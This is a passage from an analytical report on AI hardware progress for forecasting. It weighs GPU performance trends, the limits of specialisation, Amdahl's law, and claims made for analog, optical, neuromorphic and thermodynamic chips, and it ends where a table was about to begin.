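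Little of this kind of gain is left. According to Dally's talk, instruction overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs is down to about 11%. A rival that removed it completely would gain at most about 12% (1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12). Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* makes the related claim that complex instructions bring a programmable chip close to the efficiency of a dedicated one. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells programmable chips, but the arithmetic supports it.

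### Trends with and without the step

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated gains separately for different number formats. The data covered 47 chips that researchers had used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023, along with 1,948 other GPUs. With 32-bit numbers, peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, or about 35% growth a year. Switching to 16-bit numbers on matrix units gave roughly another factor of ten. This estimate is uncertain because only eight chips in the data supported that combination. Their average gain was about eight, while the H100 reached 15. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so the switch immediately gave users about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate.

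*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster growth. It covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and fits an exponential curve to each specification.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit peak speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
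| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit peak speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their estimate differs from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI included many less common devices, and it analysed matrix units separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both on one curve because the two kinds of unit compete for space on the same chip. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for those years. The 62% curve therefore includes the one-time step.

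Growth of 62% a year over 18 years comes to a factor of about 6,100. As a rough correction, removing a single tenfold step leaves a factor of about 610, or 43% a year. Both rates describe the past correctly, but 62% is right for the future only if designers keep finding steps of similar size. Otherwise, 43% is the better guess.

Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves object to "Huang's law", a trend that mixes formats much more freely. Named after Nvidia's chief executive, it describes AI chips improving a thousandfold in eight years, or 138% a year. It compares a 2016 chip doing 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with a 2024 chip doing 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, a figure that includes a factor of two for skipping zeros. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the change of format accounts for a factor of about four. Without that and the zeros, the gain is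 about 130-fold, or 84% a year. The starting point still inflates this figure, because 2016 was the year before matrix units arrived.

The slowest rows of the table deserve as much attention as the fastest. If the trends continued for ten years, a dollar would buy about 30 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but only about twice the memory bandwidth. Training would get most of the benefit, and generating text for a single user very little. (The per-dollar rows are less certain than the others. Nvidia doesn't usually publish prices for these chips, and the study had to drop about a third of them.)

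Specialising for AI has also made some chips slower at other work. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has fallen since the H100 came out in 2022. The B300, from 2025, has so little 64-bit hardware that AMD's best chip from the same year is about 63 times as fast at that work.

### Prices and margins

Price-performance depends on chip prices as well as engineering. Epoch AI has estimated the average performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023, using the bit-adjusted measure TPP and constant 2025 dollars. This average grew by about 49% a year to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one big product change in the middle can't support much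 extrapolation, though a longer comparison happens to give the same annual rate. Nvidia's GB300 provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

At the end of 2025, with the H100's performance per dollar set at 1, the GB300 scored 2.3, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 and Google's TPU v6e 5.9. The TPU's score is about two and a half times the GB300's, but this gap doesn't measure the advantage of Google's more specialised design, because Epoch AI prices the chips differently. It uses what customers pay for Nvidia's chips, including Nvidia's margin, and roughly what Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for theirs. If Nvidia's margin were three-quarters of the price, an illustrative figure, the GB300 would score 9.3 at cost, well above the TPU.

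A company that designs its own chips may get cheaper compute without having a better design. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, price-performance would jump for everyone without any technical progress. A forecaster who mistook this jump for a gain from specialisation would expect it to repeat.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Dally compares the K20X of 2012, which did about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100 of 2022, which does 4,000 trillion at 8 bits. His later talk extends the comparison to Blackwell, for a total gain of 5,000 times. The talk gives no figure for the gain from complex instructions, but dividing the total by the other factors leaves about 13.

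| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Kepler to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two large dies in one GPU | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 5,000 |

On this account, design contributed a factor of 400 up to the H100, and manufacturing a factor of only 2.5. The last factor in the table comes mostly from making the product bigger, rather than from design or manufacturing. A GPU made of two dies does twice the work with twice the silicon.

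Dally's split probably understates manufacturing. He credits number formats with a factor of four for each halving of the bits, because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip's peak speed usually only doubles. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4 rather than 16, and the remaining factor of four most likely comes from extra transistors. Dally also measures manufacturing by performance per watt rather than by how many circuits fit on a chip. The scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older manufacturing processes, imply that the move from 16 to 5 nanometres alone shrank a circuit to about a fifth of its area. But more circuits per chip help only if the chip has the power to run them, so neither measure is adequate by itself.

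Fuchs and Wentzlaff reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They analysed published benchmark results for 24 video games and found that frame rates had risen by a factor of 13 to 16 across GPU generations, with specialisation accounting for a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6. Both results can be true because the two comparisons start at different stages of specialisation. GPUs were already specialised for graphics when the video game comparison began, so the large gain from specialising had already occurred. Nvidia's AI comparison begins with a chip built for graphics and scientific computing, when its designers had done little to adapt it to neural networks.

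### Why a faster matrix unit doesn't speed up everything

All these figures are for peak speed. Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole program. If a share p of the running time goes to work that a new chip speeds up by a factor s, the whole program speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If matrix arithmetic takes 90% of a program's running time and a new matrix unit does it 100 times as fast, the program takes 0.10 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its former time, so it runs about 9.2 times as fast. With an infinitely fast matrix unit, it would run 10 times as fast.

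*Defying Moore* shows this effect in measurements of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. During training on Nvidia's V100, convolutions (the part that uses the matrix units) took 41% of the time and batch normalisation, a simple rescaling step, took 40%. On the newer A100, convolutions took 31% and batch normalisation took 50%, so further improvements to the matrix units would speed up training less than before.

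*Defying Moore* extends Amdahl's law to three kinds of work, limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and asks what newer factories alone can do. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres fits 6.7 times as much computing hardware in the same area and lets it run 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up by 14.5. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the process. For a language model, the article puts 64% of the time in arithmetic, 26% in memory traffic and 10% in delays. If delays shrink with the square root of the extra hardware, by a factor of 2.6, the gain is

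1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

A 14.5-fold gain in arithmetic becomes a 2.9-fold gain for the model. The article's formula predicted that the A100 would run six standard benchmarks 1.8 to 2.4 times as fast as the V100. The measured gains were 1.2 to 2.2 times, so the formula was, if anything, slightly optimistic.

The article also claims that a specialised design made at 12 nanometres could beat the A100 and even the H100. The claim is based on modelling and simulation, which are weaker evidence than a working chip. If the claim is right, better design could still have improved on those GPUs by a good deal.

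The shares of running time in Amdahl's law aren't fixed, however. Researchers choose networks that suit the hardware, and a matrix unit gives a larger speedup to a network that spends more of its time on matrix arithmetic. This raises the maximum speedup for deep learning, but not for approaches whose calculations can't change in the same way.

### How much is left

Dally's list also gives a rough estimate of the remaining gains. Complex instructions can provide about another 10%. Sparsity, the skipping of zeros, might give another factor of two if networks still work well with three-quarters of their parameters at zero instead of half. Dally lists lower density as a research direction.

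Smaller number formats produced the largest gains in the past, but there is little room to shrink them further. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues call further decreases implausible on physical and functional grounds. Nvidia's 4-bit format gains accuracy by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and cutting off rare extreme values, so that the 16 steps lie closer together. According to the summary of Dally's talk, the result is on a par with 6-bit formats. Spacing the values logarithmically would also help. According to his earlier slides, the worst rounding error with 4 bits is 9% for logarithmic numbers, 13% for floating-point numbers and 33% for whole numbers. If such techniques made 2-bit arithmetic good enough, the gain would be between twofold and fourfold, depending on whether speed followed the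 usual rule or the energy of multiplication.

Multiplying these guesses gives 1.1 × 2 × 2 ≈ 4 at the low end and 1.1 × 4 × 2 ≈ 9 at the high end. Cotra's 2020 estimate of a sixfold gain falls in the same range, though part of that gain has since been achieved. Design improvements contributed a factor of 400 in the ten years to 2022. At that pace, the remaining gains would run out in two to four years.

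An estimate like this can include only ideas that engineers already have, which is a good reason to distrust it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to avoid this problem by extrapolating the relation between physical resources and actual performance in past chips to 5 nanometres, the last manufacturing process they expected. They used this to estimate the "accelerator wall", their term for the best performance a specialised chip can reach once transistors stop improving. They assumed that returns diminish as chips grow for the low projections, and that they don't for the high ones.

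| Task and type of chip | Speed gain already achieved | Further speed gain | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64 | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| Graphics, GPUs | 16 | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Image-recognition networks, FPGAs | 22.5 | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 600 | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |

Factories have since gone beyond 5 nanometres, where the paper had placed the limit. The neural-network row is also the least reliable. It rests on four years of work with reprogrammable chips running two networks from 2012 and 2014, and the paper warns that young fields are harder to predict than mature ones. Specialisation had already made those chips up to six times better for a given amount of hardware, a far larger gain than for graphics. The paper predicts that this gain will also level off as methods mature.

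Their reasons are more convincing than their numbers. A summary on the blog of SIGARCH, a computer-architecture group, describes two limits. When a task has one simple and fixed hardware form, as cryptocurrency mining has, designers soon run out of ways to improve it. And when a design gains speed by adding more parallel units, it needs more transistors, so its gains slow when progress in chip manufacturing slows. Both limits are likely to apply to matrix multiplication, which is about as simple and parallel as a task can be.

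Energy use also limits the gains. Nvidia's researchers built a small 5-nanometre test chip that does 95.6 trillion operations per joule on language-model arithmetic, and Dally lists the H100 at 9 trillion. That suggests efficiency could improve about tenfold, but the test chip's figure was measured under favourable conditions, using 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and the chip's lowest voltage. At that voltage the chip runs at 152 megahertz, compared with 1,760 at its highest, so a company that wanted both the best efficiency and the full speed might need more than ten times as much silicon. This would not be worthwhile if electricity were cheap and chips were expensive.

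Thermodynamic limits are far from constraining chip efficiency. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the test chip uses over three million times as much for each operation. Most of the energy in a real system is used to move charge along wires, especially to and from memory. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a 16-bit multiplication takes about 1 picojoule, fetching a 32-bit number from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit takes 5, and fetching it from a separate memory chip takes 640.

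### Groq, Cerebras and Taalas

The most specialised AI chips of 2025 and 2026 aim to avoid fetching data from separate memory chips. Groq's and Cerebras's use on-chip memory, while Taalas's have the model hard-wired into them. With a small model of 8 gigabytes, for example, memory bandwidth limits Nvidia's B200 to 1,000 tokens a second for one user, while Cerebras's WSE-3 could in principle generate 2.6 million.

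No real system will get near the second figure. Suppose a GPU spends 90% of its time per token reading parameters and the rest passing results from layer to layer. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the reading time would make the chip 10 times as fast, so the speedup stays below 10 whether bandwidth is 100 or 2,600 times as high. For the same reason, a company's claim to be many times faster than a GPU means little unless the company names the model, the number format, the number of users served together and the GPU system used for comparison. A GPU serving one user is a weak baseline, since it produces far more output per dollar when serving a hundred.

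These chips gain speed by giving up memory capacity. Despite its size, the WSE-3 has less than a quarter of the B200's memory. Groq's chips are of ordinary size and hold far less, so a large model has to be spread over many of them. If each held half a gigabyte, a 70-gigabyte model would fill 140 chips, with no room left for users' conversations. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, which is evidence that customers value fast responses highly but doesn't show how much better the chip is.

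Taalas takes specialisation to its limit by building a model's parameters into the chip's wiring. The chip never has to fetch the parameters, though it still needs memory for each user's conversation, but it can run only the model it was made for. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as a typical time from logic design to a working chip. Unless Taalas can change the parameters without repeating most of that process, each model will already be old when its chip is ready.

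The three designs differ a good deal in how much they could help with training. Extra bandwidth does little for ordinary pretraining. A Taalas chip can't train its model at all, because training consists of changing the parameters. Groq's and Cerebras's memory can be rewritten, which makes their chips candidates for reinforcement learning, where generating text takes much of the time. If generation took 80% of the time and a new chip did it 10 times as fast, the whole process would be 3.6 times as fast. Dean forecasts that reinforcement learning will take up most of training compute by 2027, so chips sold for inference could also affect training dates.

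### Is tenfold a good guess?

In an online discussion of what might speed up AI, one participant was willing to bet that custom hardware would give less than a tenfold gain over what other leading AI companies use, and would have been surprised by a gain of more than a hundredfold. Another, who admitted to having given the question very little thought, found a hundredfold gain from a custom chip less far-fetched than a further hundredfold gain from something exotic, since GPUs are far less parallel than a brain.

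For training large neural networks, the first guess fits the evidence well. The remaining design improvements could raise peak speed by a factor of perhaps 4 to 9, and the best test chip is about 10 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Real programs would gain less because of Amdahl's law. A hundredfold gain would require an improvement that no one has listed.

A ceiling of ten is probably too low for fast responses to a single user, at least with small models. The necessary bandwidth already exists, and engineers can work on reducing the other delays.

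The guess also depends on its baseline. Deep learning already has chips built for it, so it has had most of its gain from specialised hardware, while work that still runs on CPUs may have the whole gain ahead. Dally lists an earlier accelerator for genetics, Darwin, that sped up the assembly of long DNA sequences by as much as 15,000 times, and the first mining chips brought a gain of about 1,000 times. Gains of that size need a stable calculation that a designer can fix in hardware, which an approach to AI that still changes every year doesn't offer.

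### Hardware gains that look like better algorithms

Some of the benefit of a specialised chip appears only after programmers adapt their methods to it. Forecasters often credit this part of the gain to algorithms. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is an example.

Attention is the part of a language model that compares each token with the others. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a full comparison produces a table of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 megabytes at 16 bits per score, and a model makes many such tables. A simple program writes the table to memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights to memory and reads them back. These four transfers take about 0.16 milliseconds on an H100. If each token is described by 128 numbers, the arithmetic takes only about 0.03 milliseconds at peak speed, so the chip's matrix units are idle most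 of the time.

FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's own fast memory. It keeps running totals, so it can turn scores into weights without holding the whole table at once. When training needs the scores again, FlashAttention recalculates them. The result is the same apart from rounding, and the program finishes sooner even though it does more arithmetic.

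Whether FlashAttention's speedup counts as algorithmic progress depends on how researchers measure compute. A researcher who counts operations will find that FlashAttention saves none and only brings the chip closer to its peak speed. If a researcher instead estimates compute from the number of chips, the hours they ran and a standard figure for how busy they were, the same model now seems to need less compute, which looks like a better algorithm. And if developers use the saved time to train on longer texts, the model improves and researchers again attribute the gain to algorithms.

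Software can contribute a substantial part of the gains. Dally reports that Nvidia's systems improved by up to 6.7 times in standard training benchmarks over two and a half years, including up to 2.5 times on unchanged A100s from software alone. If both figures came from the same benchmark, the new chip would account for a factor of only 2.7. Gains from low-precision arithmetic also depend on both hardware and software. A 4-bit chip is useless for AI until someone finds a way to keep networks accurate at 4 bits, and that method saves little time on a chip without 4-bit hardware.

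Running the old and new methods on both the old and new chips shows how much of a gain depends on using the new method and the new chip together. Suppose the old method runs at speed 1 on the old chip and 2 on the new one, while the new method runs at 1.2 on the old chip and 6 on the new one. The new chip alone gives a factor of 2 and the new method alone a factor of 1.2, which multiply to 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.5 appears only when both are used. A forecaster can include this factor in either the hardware term or the software term, but one who takes a hardware trend from one source and an algorithmic trend from another may well count it twice.

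## Testing claims for analog, optical and brain-like chips

Forecasts that run to 2040 or beyond require assumptions about what will follow today's digital chips, whose designs seem to have little room left for improvement. MTAIR uses one uncertain growth rate for every possible successor. *Transformative AI and Compute* instead recommends estimating how large a gain each new kind of hardware could bring and whether it could work within a decade. These estimates are hard to make from the literature because published claims of energy savings range from twofold to ten-millionfold and are rarely based on the same measure.

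Five checks make the claims easier to compare.

1. Baseline: which chip did the researchers compare theirs with, and how busy was it? A GPU serving a single user is easy to beat.
2. Workload: did the new chip run a model that people would otherwise run on a GPU, and were the results as good?
3. Conversion and data movement: does the energy figure include lasers, signal converters, memory and control electronics, or only the part that does the arithmetic?
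4. Scale: how large was the machine that someone built and measured, leaving aside simulations and projections?
5. Training: can the chip train a model, or only run a finished one?

The third check often changes the result most.

### Why cheap arithmetic isn't enough

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights (the model's parameters) and adding up the products. Analog hardware does this with physical quantities such as voltage or brightness. In analog in-memory computing, which IBM has used for speech recognition, each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The hardware can therefore do a whole column of multiplications and additions in one step, without moving the weights out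 of memory.

The rest of the computer is still digital, so converters have to turn the inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers. Suppose a digital chip spends 100 units of energy on arithmetic. An analog chip does the same arithmetic for 1 unit but spends 20 on conversion:

100 ÷ (1 + 20) ≈ 4.8.

A hundredfold saving in arithmetic produces a total gain of less than 5, and the gain would only reach 5 if arithmetic used no units at all. If both chips also use 100 units to move data to and from memory, the gain falls to 200 ÷ 121, or about 1.7.

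Converting between digital and analog signals takes a lot of power. *Green Light* (2026), a design study for optical AI chips, lists 50 milliwatts for a digital-to-analog converter and 30 for a fast analog-to-digital converter, but only 1.1 for the detector that receives the light. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), conversion and modulation (imprinting data on the light) will dominate energy use unless designers reuse each converted signal many times, lower the precision or run the converters more slowly.

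Larger matrices allow more multiplications per conversion. Multiplying N inputs by an N × N grid of weights takes N² multiplications but only 2N conversions, N on the way in and N on the way out. With 16 inputs, that is one conversion for every 8 multiplications, and with 1,024 inputs it is one for every 512. *LightMat-HP* (2026) reports this kind of improvement for a system that combines optics and electronics. The system's efficiency rose from 1.2 billion operations per joule on 16 × 16 matrices to 39 billion on 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The higher figure only matches the efficiency of Nvidia's RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card.

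The count of 2N conversions also holds only if the weights stay in place. An optical core with a 64 × 64 grid holds 4,096 weights, so a 70-billion-parameter model would have to pass through it in about 17 million pieces. When the model generates one token for one user, the core uses each weight once and then replaces it, which adds a conversion for every multiplication. An in-memory chip avoids this only if it can hold the entire model. Training is harder still because it rewrites every weight many times, and analog memory cells are difficult to set precisely.

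### Computing with light

In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent an input. A modulator dims the beam in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the light from many beams. Two companies described large processors of this general kind in *Nature* in April 2025. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported the companies' claim that these processors do useful tasks better than electronic chips.

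*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026), by Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence, gives specifications for two optical processors. Lightelligence's PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, and Lightmatter's Envise has four 128 × 128 cores. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives efficiency figures for PACE and for Taichi, another optical chip. Microsoft has built an analog optical computer, which Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, published in *Nature* in 2025.

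| Machine | Trillion operations per joule | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Taichi | 160 | The optical chip only |
| PACE | 4.2 | The packaged accelerator without its laser |
| PACE | 2.4 | The same, with the laser |
| Envise | 0.8 | Electrical and optical power, 16-bit format |
| Analog optical computer | 500 | A projected machine, 8-bit weights |
| Nvidia H100 | 4.5 | A GPU system, 8-bit numbers |

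The H100 figure, from Kalinin and colleagues, is half of what Dally lists for the same chip, probably because they don't count the gain from skipping zeros. Even against this lower figure, PACE with its laser included is about half as efficient as the H100. PACE's control electronics use an old 28-nanometre process, so a newer version should do better.

PACE has a stronger claim on speed. It solved Ising problems, a standard type of optimisation problem with many interacting yes-or-no choices, about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. Each step of such a calculation has to wait for the one before, so a GPU can't make full use of its parallel units. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* also presents low latency as a main strength, particularly for networks that apply one layer repeatedly. Low latency could matter for some kinds of AI,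 but it doesn't make a large language model cheaper to train.

Envise does best on the workload check. It ran unmodified standard networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT, and on one image test it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic without retraining. But it does 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. The H100 GPU does about 2.2 trillion per joule if its 8-bit figure is halved to allow for 16-bit numbers, so it is still nearly three times as efficient. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's founder concedes that even if the arithmetic used almost no energy, data movement would still limit the gain. The company now concentrates on optical links between chips, and that decision is better evidence about the near future than Envise's benchmark results.

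Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversion between analog and digital signals. Sixteen tiny LEDs shine through modulators whose pixels hold the weights, sixteen detectors add up the light, and analog electronics do the remaining steps and set the LEDs for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats the rounds until the signals stop changing, and only then converts the answer into digital form. This design suits equilibrium models, networks that apply the same weights repeatedly until the output settles. The repetition also limits the damage from noise, because each round moves the signals back towards the same answer.

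The projected 500 trillion operations per joule would be over 100 times the GPU's figure, but it is for a design with 100 million weights that nobody has built. The existing machine has 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks one after another. It classified small images of digits and clothes, and its answers matched a digital simulation's 99.8% of the time, which is good evidence that the optics work as intended.

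The optics did only a small part of the computation, though. The digital layer that prepares each picture has 12,544 weights, so it does about five times as many multiplications as the optical part does in nine rounds. The signals settle within 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled them for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long, to get a stable reading. They also trained the networks on a digital copy of the machine.

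An earlier version of Microsoft's analog optical computer had 64 weights in 2023, according to *Microsoft Points to an Analog Optical Computer as a Potential Solution*. If the number of weights keeps quadrupling every two years, it will reach 100 million in the mid-2040s. Progress could be much faster, because light modulators with 4 million pixels already exist. The harder task is to shrink the optics into modules about 4 centimetres across and join 25 or more of them.

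Sceptics object that optical arithmetic has never beaten transistors in practice. They argue that optical transistors are less efficient than electronic ones, and that merely sending an 8-bit analog signal by light takes more energy than an 8-bit multiplication in silicon. Supporters reply that useful designs don't need optical transistors, since modulators and interferometers (devices that combine beams so that they reinforce or cancel each other) can do the matrix arithmetic. They are right on that point, since PACE, Envise and Microsoft's machine all work without optical transistors. But their reply doesn't address the energy needed to get data into and out of optical form, and the measured systems are still less energy-efficient than GPUs overall. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), which covers a related class of optical devices, also leaves open whether those devices can win on a matched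 benchmark of whole systems.

### Brain-like chips and language models

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory beside the arithmetic circuits and by having each unit work mainly when a signal reaches it. In Intel's Loihi 2, 120 cores run small programs called neurons, which keep their own state and send one another messages. A neuron that sends no messages creates little work for the others.

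IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip for running trained networks, borrows mainly the first feature by storing the weights next to the arithmetic units. Its gains come from the same source as those of Groq and Cerebras, so a forecaster who has already allowed for on-chip memory would double-count them by treating NorthPole as a new technology.

Loihi 2 is less like a GPU. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well it suits language models, using a 370-million-parameter model that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. Most of the model's weights can take only three values (zero, or plus or minus a fixed amount), so additions replace multiplications. A running summary of the text replaces attention. They implemented one block of the model on one chip and used a 32-chip system to estimate the performance of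 the whole model. They compared it with the same model on an H100 and with ordinary models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power GPU. These are the results for texts of 16,000 tokens.

| Chip and model | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model (estimate) | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
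| H100, same model | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Jetson, Qwen model with 500 million parameters | 12.6 | 1,200 | 3,617 | 5.3 |

When generating text, Loihi 2 seems to use 24 times less energy than the H100, but the H100 baseline is very weak. The model's parameters take up 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the H100's memory bandwidth would allow nearly 5,000 tokens a second, yet it produced only 13.5. The software probably left the chip idle almost all the time. When reading a long text, where a GPU can process many tokens at once, the H100 was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and four times as energy-efficient.

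The Jetson is a fairer comparison, since both systems target low-power devices. Abreu and colleagues claim up to three times the speed and half the energy. But the systems ran different models, and the adapted model averaged 39.6% on a set of language tests while the Qwen model averaged 51.1%. The researchers think better training could close much of this gap. For now, part of the saving comes from running a worse model. The speed and energy comparison also covers only inference.

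The result still supports a modest gain for one user on a small device, but it is weak evidence of a gain in data centres, where operators can serve many users at once.

### Chips that sample from noise

Digital chips use energy to suppress random electrical noise. Thermodynamic chips instead use the noise to make random choices, which is useful because generating images or text involves drawing samples from a probability distribution.

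The start-up Extropic has proposed a machine built from a grid of circuits that flip randomly between two states. Each circuit's neighbours adjust its odds through connections whose strengths are the model's parameters. The chip updates half of the grid, then the other half, and repeats until the pattern is close to a sample from the distribution the model has learned. A single grid works poorly on varied data because it gets stuck in one type of pattern. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) therefore chains several grids together, and each one removes a little noise from the image it receives.

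They estimate the energy for one image as

steps × rounds per step × circuits in the grid × energy per update.

Running 8 steps of 250 rounds each on a 70 × 70 grid, at about 2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-15 joules) per update, would take about 20 billionths of a joule. The paper concludes that the machine could match a GPU on a simple image test using around one ten-thousandth of the energy.

Extropic had built and measured the random-bit circuit, which takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce a new random value. The researchers calculated the energy used by the wiring, the clock and the circuits that set the odds, and simulated the complete machine on GPUs. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists a prototype chip and a test platform that links such chips to an ordinary processor, both from 2025, but neither is the machine in the estimate.

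The GPU baseline is reasonable, and even favours the GPU, because Jelinčič and colleagues assume that the GPU reaches the efficiency on its specification sheet. The workload is less convincing, because the 10,000-fold figure applies to tiny pictures of clothing in pure black and white. For small colour photographs, the researchers had to add a neural network to translate between images and random bits. This network was about a tenth the size of the one a purely neural system needed, so the total improvement was roughly tenfold. Making the random part more efficient would hardly help, because the neural network still runs on ordinary hardware.

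Other groups have built more of the hardware, but for different tasks. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a physical machine that samples from bell curves and does linear algebra, as a proof of principle. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* presents a much larger system of adjustable random bits. Its lead researcher considers it an open question whether such hardware can beat the alternatives on cost and speed. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), the existing hardware is reprogrammable digital chips, and the largest gains depend on magnetic devices that are still projections. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) claims a ten-millionfold saving and describes the remaining work as engineering, but the saving is theoretical, so a forecaster should give it almost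 no weight.

Thermodynamic chips have a plausible route to training. Training Extropic's kind of model consists largely of drawing samples and comparing them with real data, and the chip is meant to draw samples efficiently. So far, the company has done this training only in simulation.

### Numbers a forecaster can defend

Jelinčič and colleagues cite the hardware lottery as a reason to look beyond today's workloads, since researchers designed large language models for GPUs. That is a good reason to give new chips some chance of success, but success would require both a chip that works at scale and a competitive model that suits it. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of both is only 9%, unless success with one makes the other more likely.

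For each family of chips, a forecaster needs a probability of success, a start date and a range of gains. The estimates below are judgements, and someone could reasonably halve or double any of the probabilities. Success means that by 2040 a company sells systems that do a commercially important kind of AI work for no more than half the full cost of doing it on digital chips made in the same year.

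| Family | Chance of success by 2040 | Earliest start | Gain if it succeeds | Work that benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | 15% | 2030 | 2–5 times | Running models whose weights rarely change |
| Optical arithmetic | 15% | 2032 | 2–5 times | Large matrices used repeatedly, and fast step-by-step calculations |
| Neuromorphic | 20% | 2029 | 2–10 times | Single-user inference and networks with little activity |
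| Thermodynamic | 5% | 2032 | 2–10 times | Models that spend most of their effort on sampling |

The upper limit of 5 for analog and optical chips reflects conversion overhead, as in the example above. Removing most conversions, as Microsoft hopes to do, could raise that limit, so a careful forecaster would allow a small chance of a much larger gain. Neuromorphic chips have the earliest date because Intel already makes them from ordinary transistors. The limit of 10 for thermodynamic chips comes from Extropic's colour-image result.

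If the four chances were independent, the chance that at least one family succeeds would be about 45%. The true figure is probably lower, because all four compete with the same improving digital chips and need customers to rewrite software. Multiplying their gains together would also be a mistake, because a calculation that runs on an optical chip can't also run on a neuromorphic one.

A forecast that treats training compute as the bottleneck should use much smaller probabilities, perhaps a third of those in the table, because none of these machines has trained a large model. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because it relies heavily on generating text.

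For each run of a simulation, the forecaster would draw whether a hardware family succeeds, when it starts and how large its gain is, and then apply the gain only to the work that benefits. Using a single growth rate for all runs would instead turn a 15% chance of a fourfold gain into about 23% more compute in every run (averaging in logarithms), although the hardware should add nothing in 85% of them.

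## Giving each path its own hardware gain

A new chip helps only the work that suits it, so a forecast with several paths to HLMI needs a separate hardware term for each one. Path i has enough compute once

B(t) × P(t) × G_i(t) × A_i(t) ≥ R_i.

The budget B and price-performance P are the same for every path, while the algorithmic gain A_i and the required compute R_i differ. The new term is the path's hardware gain G_i, which is how much useful work the path gets from a dollar of hardware, relative to a reference path. Most current price trends describe AI chips, so training large neural networks is a convenient reference path, with G set to 1. A path whose calculations run a tenth as efficiently on the same chips has a G of 0.1, which a custom chip could raise.

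Most paths mix several kinds of calculation. If a share s of the operations runs at relative speed v, then

G = 1 ÷ (s₁ ÷ v₁ + s₂ ÷ v₂ + …).

This is Amdahl's law with shares of operations in place of shares of time, and the slow operations largely determine G. A path that does 90% of its operations at full speed and 10% at a hundredth of full speed has a G of 1 ÷ (0.9 + 10), or about 0.09.

The table gives rough values for today's AI chips. The last column is a judgement based on the measurements below, and any entry could be several times too high or too low.

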